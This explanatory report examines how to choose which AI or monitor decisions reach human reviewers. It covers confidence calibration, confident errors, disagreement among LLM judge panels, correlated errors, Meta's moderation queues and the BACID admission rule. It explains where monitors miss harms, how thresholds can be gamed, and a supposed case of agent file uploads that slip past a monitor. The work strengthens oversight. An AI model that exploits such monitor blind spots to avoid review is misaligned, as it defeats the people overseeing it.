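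A company that always reviews the 1,000 least confident cases needs only discrimination, because it uses only the order of the confidence scores. A company that applies Chow's rule also needs calibration. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several ways to correct confidence after training. One of them, Platt scaling, passes every score through the same fitted curve, which can make the scores more accurate but won't improve a bad ranking.

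Language models tend to be overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. The gap depended on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, then estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. Life tables supplied the true probabilities.

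| Guess must be within | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. Their confidence still fell as the task got harder, so ranking cases from least to most confident would put the hard ones first. But a fixed confidence cut-off could send reviewers too many easy cases and too few hard ones. Stated confidence tracked true probability much better in models built to reason before answering, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others.

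ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them nearly impossible to answer without having been at a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer with 90% confidence adds 0.81, and a right one adds only 0.01, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options, and honestly stating 25% confidence, gives 0.1875.

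Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of the newest. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but a model can do worse than honest guessing only if its confidence is badly off.

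The models in both studies are older than today's best, whose confidence may be more or less reliable. Reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, can damage calibration, according to research cited in *Position* (2026).

Even a model with useful confidence estimates may not defer when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models that could decline to answer and raised the penalty for wrong answers. The quality of the confidence estimates stayed about the same, but the models didn't decline more often as the penalty rose. It therefore seems safer for a company to collect the model's confidence estimates and apply the cut-off itself than to let the model decide when to ask for help.

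### Confident errors

The main weakness of uncertainty sampling is that it never sends reviewers the cases where the model is confident and wrong. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Google Research, 2021) calls these cases "unknown unknowns", to distinguish them from mistakes the model makes with low confidence.

A well-calibrated monitor can still make confident errors. In the worked example, 20 harmful actions were among 99,000 that nobody reviewed. A perfectly calibrated monitor could give each of the 99,000 a 0.02% chance of harm, and all 20 would still go through. These errors can also persist, because nobody labels an error that nobody reviews, and the next version of the monitor may well repeat it.

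In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to look for such errors. They tested two classifiers that helped advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech or adult content. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted pages they thought a classifier would get wrong. The workers earned up to 50 cents for each success, with more for errors the classifier had made more confidently. Other people checked the answers.

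Random sampling alone would have found the same errors slowly. Less than 0.1% of web pages contained hate speech. If a classifier correctly identified 95% of those pages, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it had missed. The researchers therefore compared the workers with a stronger method, which sampled equally from every level of the classifier's confidence and so included many more uncertain cases than a random sample would.

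| | Pages found by paid workers | Sample across confidence levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: share that were errors | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content: share that were errors | over 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the comparison sample were near the decision boundary. The researchers acknowledge that they could have found more errors by sampling only low-confidence pages, but this would have missed the errors the classifier made with high confidence.

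A new model trained on some of the pages the workers found could classify others quite accurately, which suggests that the original classifiers had failed on whole types of page. But a model trained on the workers' pages did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' pages. Labeling more uncertain cases would therefore probably not have fixed the confident errors.

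In the experiment, ordinary people could find confident errors for 50 cents or less per error, which should worry any company whose users have a reason to evade its monitor. We can't tell from the experiment how common these errors were, because the workers were looking for them and earned more for finding them.

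## Does disagreement between models show which cases need a person?

Disagreement between models is a good sign that a person should look at a case, and it exposes some of the confident errors that uncertainty sampling misses. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a case is fine, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on the same software tasks, describes a useful disagreement. The researchers had missed an incorrect code translation and noticed it only because a second model, which they were trying for cost reasons, gave a different result.

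### Query by committee

The idea began as a way to choose which examples to label. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed the following loop:

1. Train several models on the same labeled examples, so that all of them fit the examples but differ elsewhere.
2. Find an unlabeled example that half the models put in one class and half in the other.
3. Ask a person for the label, add it to the training set, and train the models again.

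They illustrated it with a guessing game in which the models have to learn a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1. Each label reveals only whether a chosen number is above or below the cut-off. Suppose the labels so far show that the cut-off is between 0.4 and 0.6. A random number falls outside that range 80% of the time, and its label adds nothing because every model already gives the right answer. A number the models disagree on has to be inside the range, and labeling one near the middle cuts the range roughly in half.

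In this game, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of labels when examples are chosen at random, but exponentially when they are chosen because a committee of models disagrees on them. Seung and colleagues proved this only for simple mathematical problems with error-free labels. They also noted that examples that split the committee become rarer as the models improve, so each one takes longer to find.

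With more than two classes or an odd number of models, an even split may be impossible. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* measures disagreement with vote entropy, which applies the entropy formula to the shares of votes instead of to one model's probabilities. For five models:

- A 3–2 split gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97 bits.
- A 5–0 vote gives 1 × 0 = 0 bits.

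The paper then divides by the logarithm of the committee size, which turns 0.97 into 0.42. This doesn't change the ranking if every case gets the same number of votes.

### Confident models that disagree

Vote entropy can rank cases very differently from a single model's uncertainty. Suppose five monitors each estimate the chance that each of two actions is harmful, and a monitor votes "harmful" when its estimate is above 50%.

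| | Estimates from the five monitors | Vote | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 55%, 55%, 55%, 55%, 55% | 5–0 | 0 |
| Second action | 95%, 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 3–2 | 0.97 |

Uncertainty sampling with any one of these monitors would send the first action to a reviewer and skip the second, while disagreement routing would do the opposite. At least two of the monitors must be badly wrong about the second action or applying a different standard, and no confidence threshold on a single monitor would reveal this problem.

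Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model can expose confident errors in practice. One model answered a question, and a second model read the answer and calculated how improbable its wording was. In their illustration, one model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the other assigns that year a low probability. (The right answer is 1941.)

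On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's uncertainty. For one pair of similar-sized models the figures were 90% and 50%, so the first model's uncertainty was no better than chance. But when Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with a supporting text, its own uncertainty did better, scoring 86% compared with 77% for the surprise of a second model, Qwen-7B. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters. Still, the check takes little compute because the second model only reads the answer and doesn't write one.

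### From preference learning to panels of judges

Christiano and colleagues made early use of a committee in AI training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained several reward models to predict which of two clips of behavior a person would prefer, then asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They described this method as a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

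Today, the committee is often a panel of language-model judges, which grade other models' work. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge 20,000 pairs, each with an accounting rule and a passage from a company's accounts. All three models agreed on 55.8% of the pairs, and their shared answer became the label. Human analysts, who could not see the models' answers, labeled the other 8,800 or so. This saved more than half of the human work, but if all three models made the same mistake, it went straight into the dataset.

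### What "Trust or Escalate" guarantees

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a statistical guarantee for judges that may decline to answer. A user picks a target, such as 85% agreement with human preferences, and the method works in three steps:

1. Run the same judge several times, each time with a few examples of human preferences, to imitate different annotators. The judge's confidence is low when the runs disagree.
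2. On about 500 pairs of answers with human labels, try confidence cut-offs from the strictest downward. Keep lowering the cut-off as long as a cautious estimate of the error rate stays within the target.
3. Start with a cheap judge. If its confidence is below its cut-off, pass the pair to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, give no verdict.

The judges are guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, to reach the target rate of agreement with people on the pairs they decide. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of pairs when it judged all of them. The cascade of judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on the 79.1% of pairs it decided, and cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions. With a target of 85%, the cascade decided 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials.

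The cascade's cost depends on the number of runs per judge. With one run and an 80% target, it cost about a fifth as much as having GPT-4 judge everything once. With five runs and an 85% target, it cost 2.8 times as much.

In this method, "escalate" means passing a pair to a stronger model. A company could send the undecided pairs to people. That would be about a fifth of all pairs at the 80% target and more than a third at 85%.

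The guarantee also covers only average agreement. Like overall accuracy, this is a poor standard for rare harms, because a monitor that never flags anything would easily meet it. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the 500 labeled ones. The guarantee held when Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from different chatbots, but someone trying to fool the judges could deliberately break that assumption.

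### What happens if monitors share their mistakes?

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and a person reviews any action that at least one of them flags. All three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of harmful actions if their errors are independent, but 10% if their errors coincide. For a company with 100 harmful actions a day, that means an average of one unflagged harmful action every ten days in the first case and ten every day in the second. Monitors with coinciding errors would also disagree less often, which people could easily mistake for a sign that the monitors work well.

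Real monitors are somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. For two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions, the formula becomes 1% + ρ × 9%.

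| Error correlation (ρ) | Harmful actions both miss | Share of one monitor's misses that the other flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The two middle values are close to correlations that researchers have measured.

### How similar are language models' errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Disagreement routing misses these shared errors because it sends a case to a person only when the models' answers differ. Pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even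 when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after accounting for those models' accuracy.

More recent studies measure how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts the number of models (n) and their average error correlation (ρ) into an equivalent number of independent votes. Here that is 9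 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

| Panel's vote | Number of items | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 9.1% |
| Split | 681 | 36.9% |

A split verdict was four times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one. Someone who reviewed every split item would have seen about 90% of the panel's errors, but those items made up 68% of the total. The unanimous verdicts were more disappointing, because only about 0.02% of them would have been wrong if the models' errors had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the error rates for both split and unanimous verdicts are probably lower in clearer tasks.

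Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
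| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The correlation of 0.56 is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.68, because such accurate judges make few errors on 400 pairs. Strong judges can still be a good choice despite this correlation. By the formula above, two judges with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong about 5% of the time, compared with about 16% for two with 66% accuracy and a correlation of 0.20. Accuracy matters more here than independence, though the strong judges' shared errors are several times as common as they would be if the judges were independent.

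Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models in a larger panel fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, code and science, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. A company with three or more monitors should therefore count how often all of them miss the same planted harm.

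Higher confidence thresholds won't necessarily catch shared errors either. In an exploratory comparison on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models mostly gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling and disagreement routing would both leave such cases unreviewed.

### Making a panel more diverse

Using models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activations to classify claims as true or false. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. In Kohli's panel, the three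 pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers.

Changing the instructions does even less. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the output more random, and the correlation barely changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

Mixing strong and weak models does produce more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones. But weak judges create a lot of extra review work. Suppose a company's main judge is wrong in 8% of cases, and people review every case on which a second judge disagrees. Using rounded figures from the study, the formula gives:

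| Second judge | Cases sent to people | Main judge's errors among them | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (8% errors, ρ = 0.56) | 6.5% | 40% | 2 |
| Weak (34% errors, ρ = 0.07) | 35% | 55% | 8 |

The weak judge exposes more errors but needs about four times as many reviews for each one. The strong judge is the better choice when the review budget is small, even though it is less independent.

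Judges that use different methods can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' internal activations instead of their written answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of this drop came from better accuracy, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

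Giving the monitors different inputs may be more promising. If one monitor reads an agent's explanation and another sees only its commands, a misleading explanation can directly fool only the first. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measured result. The monitor that sees only commands will probably raise more false alarms because it has less information.

People may offer the most independent second opinion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. A fourth model may therefore add less than a person who reviews some of the cases on which the first three agree.

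Every extra model also costs money on every case, including the easy ones. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that the value of another judge depends on which judges are already on the panel. In Kohli's tests, five judges provided 90% of the independent information that all nine did.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Training models to be more consistent would make the check less useful without necessarily making the models more accurate.

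### When no single answer is right

Models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two programs can both do what a customer asked, and reasonable people can differ over whether an agent should install a software package without asking. Models often disagree on the same cases that divide people. In the study by Jung and colleagues, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs that the model judges decided, compared with 82% on pairs that the judges left undecided.

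Akasukpe and colleagues had three analysts each label 161 disputed accounting pairs, and the analysts were unanimous on only 81. These pairs were harder than most because they included nearly all the cases on which the three models gave three different answers. Two senior specialists then reviewed the split cases and still left two without a label.

A company can separate the two kinds of disagreement by having two people independently judge a sample of disputed cases. If they give the same answer, at least one model was probably wrong, and the label will be useful for training. If they differ, someone with the authority to set the standard has to decide the rule. A third reviewer could break the tie, but the same disagreement would recur in the next similar case.

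Recording only the majority label also hides the disagreement from anyone who uses the data later. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, comparing model judges with a pooled human label often makes the models appear to match or outperform people.

Clearer instructions can make models agree with one another more often without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested an automatic method of clarifying the written criteria that model judges use. With the clarified criteria, the judges agreed with one another more often, but they didn't agree with people any more often. A company that rewrote its rules this way could have fewer disputed cases to review, even though its monitors were no more accurate than before.

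## How well does ranking cases by expected harm work?

Ranking cases by expected harm works well for stopping kinds of harm that a platform already recognizes, as long as its estimates of probability and severity are reasonable, but it works badly for harms that get low scores, because reviewers never see those cases and can't correct the scores. Social media companies have ranked posts this way for years, and their content moderation shows both effects.

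### How a platform orders its queue

Meta ranks posts for review by three factors, according to its guide *How Meta prioritizes content for review*, last updated in November 2024. They are how likely a post is to lead to harm, online or offline (severity), how quickly people are sharing it (virality), and how likely it is to break the rules. Before Meta ranked posts this way, its reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, and too many of those were minor or clearly allowed.

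Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines the total impact of violating content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. Including the chance that a post breaks the rules gives:

expected harm = chance of violation × severity per view × future views

Expected harm is p × L from the earlier formula for the value of a review, with L split into severity and reach. Reach includes only a post's future views, because a review can't undo past ones.

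The posts and numbers in this example are invented:

| Post | Chance of violation | Severity | Future views | Expected harm | With 1,000 views added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90% | 1 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Video that may incite violence | 30% | 10 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Threat in a small group | 60% | 50 | 20 | 600 | 30,600 |

Reviewers who started with the posts most likely to break the rules would open the spam first. Ranking by expected harm puts the video first and the threat last, because only 20 people will see the threat. The last column uses a version of the formula that Meta has used, according to Lykouris and Weng. It adds a constant to the predicted views before multiplying by severity. A constant of 1,000 moves the threat from last place to first, so the choice of constant can matter as much as the quality of the predictions.

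Lykouris and Weng also summarize how the queues work in *QUEST* (2021), a simulation model of content moderation developed at Facebook. A post can enter a queue when a user reports it or a classifier flags it. Each queue ranks its posts by predicted views, predicted severity and review time. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a queue that fits the reviewer's skills, such as the languages they read, and gives them the top post. A harmful post can therefore wait a long time if few reviewers read its language. *QUEST* describes a trade-off between finding the best reviewer for a post and reviewing it quickly.

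### Meta's changes since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would keep searching for illegal and high-severity violations but would usually wait for a user to report less severe ones before considering them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same for most types of problem.

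Other figures from the same quarter look less favorable. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook took action on only 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter.

SMEX, a digital rights organization, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. This is plausible because if a platform halves its removals and the same share of them are wrong, its mistakes also fall by half, even though its decisions are no more accurate. Meta's figure therefore shows that fewer people had posts wrongly removed, which is a benefit, but it is weak evidence that Meta got better at identifying violations.

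Meta has since given AI systems much more of the work. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon cut back on outside moderators hired through firms such as Accenture. In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that AI would take over more than 90% of review for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves some decisions for people, including reports to the police and the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. People make these decisions because the stakes are high, however confident the AI system is.

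Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. People post hundreds of billions of items per quarter, so even 0.05% would mean at least 100 million wrongful removals per quarter. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, so it can't be used to judge how accurate removal decisions are.

### Two faults of the two-threshold rule

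Platforms often combine ranking with the two-threshold rule, which sends reviewers only the posts that score between a lower and an upper threshold. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the upper threshold. The company's systems may remove a post that they rate as nearly certain to violate its policies, and they rank less certain cases for people to review.

Lykouris and Weng identify two faults in the rule. The first is that it uses only the average score for a type of post and ignores how much posts of that type vary. In their model, each post does some amount of harm in every period it stays on the platform, and this amount is negative if the post is worth keeping. A classifier can identify the post's type, but only a human reviewer can determine its exact harm.

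Suppose a platform removes types with an average cost above 1, keeps those below −1 and reviews those in between.

| | Mild insults | Footage of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 50%, each costing 0.1 | 10%, each costing 20 |
| Posts worth keeping | 50%, each costing −0.1 | 90%, each costing −4 |
| Average cost | 0 | −1.6 |
| What the rule does | sends to review | keeps automatically |
| Loss per period that review would avoid | 0.05 | 2 |

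The footage is valuable on average because most of it is news, but one clip in ten does serious harm. Keeping a clip without review loses an average of 2 per period (10% × 20). The insults are as borderline as possible, but a wrong decision about one hardly matters. The rule sends reviewers the insults, even though reviewing a clip would avoid 40 times as much loss as reviewing an insult.

The second fault is that fixed thresholds don't respond to the length of the queue. On a busy day, too many posts fall between the thresholds, and harmful ones stay up while they wait. On a quiet day, reviewers run out of work while the platform makes mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds. (People who learn where the thresholds are can also write posts that score just below them, which is a separate problem.)

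This second fault is less serious for a platform that ranks every available post and gives the top one to the next free reviewer, because its reviewers work further down the list on quiet days. Lykouris and Weng describe a later Meta system that does roughly this, so their criticism applies most directly to platforms that decide in advance which posts may enter the queue.

### Classify, admit, schedule

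*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* divides the platform's work into three decisions:

1. Classify. When a post arrives, the system keeps it if the average cost for its type is zero or less, and otherwise removes it.
2. Admit. The system decides whether the post should also join the queue for human review. The automatic decision stands while the post waits.
3. Schedule. The system chooses a waiting post for the reviewers. They find out its true cost and reverse the automatic decision if it was wrong.

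Leaving a post out of the queue means accepting the average loss from the automatic decision for the rest of the post's life. Adding it to the queue avoids most of this loss if the review comes soon, but makes other posts wait longer.

The researchers' admission rule, BACID (short for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay"), compares these two effects. It admits a post if:

β × a × ℓ ≥ Q

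Here a is the loss per period that review would avoid, ℓ is the number of periods for which people will view the post, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, used to estimate the delay that one more post would cause. The weight β makes the two sides comparable. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

Suppose the insults and the footage are the only two types, and both have a lifetime of 200 periods. Then β is 1/√(2 × 200) = 0.05.

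- For insults, the left side is 0.05 × 0.05 × 200 = 0.5, so an insult joins the queue only if no other insult is waiting.
- For footage, it is 0.05 × 2 × 200 = 20, so a clip joins as long as no more than 20 other clips are waiting.

The rule corrects both faults. Under it, footage posts get most of the places in the queue because they vary so much, and the platform admits fewer posts of either type when the queue is long.

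BACID schedules reviews by multiplying the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. It takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result. If 12 texts are waiting and each takes one minute, the result is 12 × 1 = 12. If 20 videos are waiting and each takes five minutes, it is 20 × 0.2 = 4, so reviewers see a text next. Harm isn't part of this calculation but still affects it, because the admission rule lets more harmful types build up longer queues.

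### How close BACID gets to the best possible result

Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its regret, which is its average loss minus the loss of an idealized benchmark. The benchmark has the same review capacity, but it has advance information on how many posts will arrive and how many reviewers will be available, and every post it admits is reviewed immediately.

A simple case shows why the extremes do badly. One post arrives in every period, and one reviewer can handle half of them. Under the benchmark, the reviewer checks half the posts, which avoids half of the possible loss. A platform that relies on AI alone avoids none of it. A platform that sends every post to the reviewer suffers at least two-thirds of the possible loss over a long run, because the queue keeps growing until most posts reach the reviewer after people have stopped viewing them.

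In the worst case, the regret of both extreme policies grows in proportion to the lifetime of the posts. The same is true of any fixed threshold that leaves some posts out, because every arriving post could be of a type it leaves out. BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so if posts stay relevant for 100 times as long, the limit on its regret grows about tenfold, while the worst-case regret of the simpler policies grows 100-fold. The researchers also proved that no policy with a fixed, non-random rule can avoid this square-root growth.

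In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while five simpler policies had much higher regret. One of the five adjusted its admissions for the expected number of posts and reviewers but not for the actual queue. Its poor result is good evidence that queue length is useful information even when a company can forecast its workload.

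However, all of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows how long each post will attract views, and that a post does the same amount of harm in every period. The last assumption doesn't hold for many agent actions. A command that deletes a database does all its damage at once, so a review ten minutes later can't prevent any of it. Blocking such commands until someone has reviewed them would be better, though a long queue would then leave agents idle.

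Related research also supports paying attention to the queue. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) derives a near-optimal scheduling rule that accounts for a model's classification errors, which can delay other cases too. The method in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) adjusts a whole set of interventions as their effects on the platform become visible. In simulations, it had the lowest overall losses in two scenarios and helped the platform recover from a sudden shock.

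### Reviewing a post for what it teaches

BACID requires the platform to know how harmful each type of post is. In practice, the platform has to learn this from reviews, so some posts are worth reviewing mainly for the labels that reviewers give them.

A common approach when information is scarce is to be optimistic about how much loss review could avoid. The system scores each type of case by the highest avoidable loss that is plausible given its labels. If reviewers have seen few examples of a type, the plausible range is wide, so the type gets a high score and reviewers should soon see more of it.

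Lykouris and Weng use a simulation to show how ranking by expected harm can fail. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the system doesn't know this at the start. Texts stay relevant for 10,000 periods and videos for 1,000. Only texts arrive for the first 5,000 periods, after which videos make up 40% of new posts.

Texts have a longer lifetime, so their queue can grow longer and the scheduler always favors it. Reviewers saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrived in the remaining 95,000 periods. With no labels, the system's estimate of the average harm from a video stayed at zero, so it kept every video. Using optimistic estimates didn't help, because even the most optimistic value for a video was lower than the value of another text.

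The researchers' solution is a second queue for posts whose labels would be informative. A post enters it under two conditions:

- The second queue is empty, so it never holds more than one post.
- The plausible range for the average cost of the post's type extends clearly above and below zero, so the system can't yet tell whether to keep or remove such posts.

The next free reviewer takes this post before any other. In the simulation, the system soon learned that videos were mostly harmful and began removing them. The extra reviews take little time because their expected number grows only with the logarithm of how long the system runs.

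The failure was extreme because the scheduling rule never assigned reviewers to the shorter queue. According to Lykouris and Weng, Facebook's system may divide reviewers' time between queues by percentage so that every queue gets some reviews. This would have produced some labels for videos, but it would not have directed reviews to the content types that most need labels.

Real platforms have far more than two types of post, too many to give each its own queue. A third version of the algorithm therefore groups types that take about the same time to review, and uses the features of posts to apply what it learns about one type to others.

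### When a wrong score is never corrected

The videos are an example of selective labels: nobody reviewed them, so no label could correct their score. The same could happen to the company in the worked example, whose reviewers find 80 of 100 harmful actions a day. Suppose the 20 they miss are all uploads of customer files to outside storage. The agents make 2,000 uploads a day, so 1% are harmful, but the monitor gives each one a 0.02% chance of harm, so none ever reaches the top 1,000.

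After 30 days, the reviewers have labeled 30,000 actions, including 2,400 harmful ones. None of the labeled actions was an upload, although the agents made 600 harmful uploads in that time. Retraining the monitor on these labels may make it better at ranking the actions it already flags, but it probably won't change how it scores uploads. If harmful uploads rose from 20 a day to 200, the share of harmful actions flagged would fall from 80% to 29%, but reviewers would still find 80 harmful actions a day.

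Checking ten randomly chosen uploads a day would use 1% of the review budget. Over 30 days, reviewers would expect to find three harmful uploads in 300 and would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the monitor's score were right, the expected number would be 0.06. To make room for these checks, the company would skip the ten lowest-ranked actions in each day's top 1,000, which probably contain less than one harmful action.

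It is hard to know that uploads are the type to check. The second queue in Lykouris and Weng's method is for types with too few labels for the system to be sure about them. Uploads would not enter that queue if reviewers had labeled hundreds of them last year, when they were all safe. The method assumes that the average harm from each type stays the same, but agents and their tools change often. Selecting some cases at random from all actions avoids the need to guess which type has become harmful.

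Platforms have some protection against selective labels because people can appeal when their posts are wrongly removed and report harmful posts they see. This protection may be getting weaker at Meta, where employees told the *Guardian* that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed, as Harrison Dupré reports. Agent actions have even less protection because often nobody outside the company knows they happened.

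Meta also has reviewers label samples of content to estimate prevalence, which is how much violating content people see. Facebook (2019) said it chose this measure partly because it includes content that nobody had detected or reported. This directly addresses the problem of selective labels, but the estimate still depends on how reviewers label the samples. In late 2025, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected their labels.

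Meta's next reports will use AI to help measure prevalence. This could allow much larger samples, but the estimate will be misleadingly low if the measuring system makes the same mistakes as the system that removes posts.

### Who decides how bad each harm is?

Severity weights are value judgments. In *Hard Questions*, Facebook admitted that it couldn't put numbers on how much worse terrorist propaganda is than other violations, and could only categorize and prioritize types of harm.

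Any way of ordering a review queue involves judgments about how harms compare, whether or not anyone writes them down. Reviewing posts in order of arrival treats a death threat and a spam link as equally urgent. Ranking categories without numbers avoids false precision, but if the top category fills the whole day, nobody reviews the rest. Reserving a percentage of review time for each category prevents this, though someone still has to choose the percentages.

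With explicit weights, people can at least see which disagreements matter. In the earlier table, the threat has a severity of 50, but under the basic formula it would need a severity above 1,250 to outrank the video. People who disagree about whether it should be 20 or 100 would therefore still get the same order. Adding 1,000 views to every post lowers the threshold to about 29, so the same disagreement determines which post comes first.

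### Late information and quiet harms

Reach is hard to estimate early, when a review would do the most good. Suppose a post will get 10,000 views, but the platform predicts only a few hundred until the post has had 8,000. Even an instant and perfect review at that point would prevent only 20% of the views.

Platforms can partly solve this by updating the ranking as posts spread. In the later Meta system that Lykouris and Weng describe, whenever a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the available post whose expected harm is changing fastest. Updating can't help with harms that are complete before anyone notices them, so for the most severe categories a platform should probably not wait for evidence that a post is spreading.

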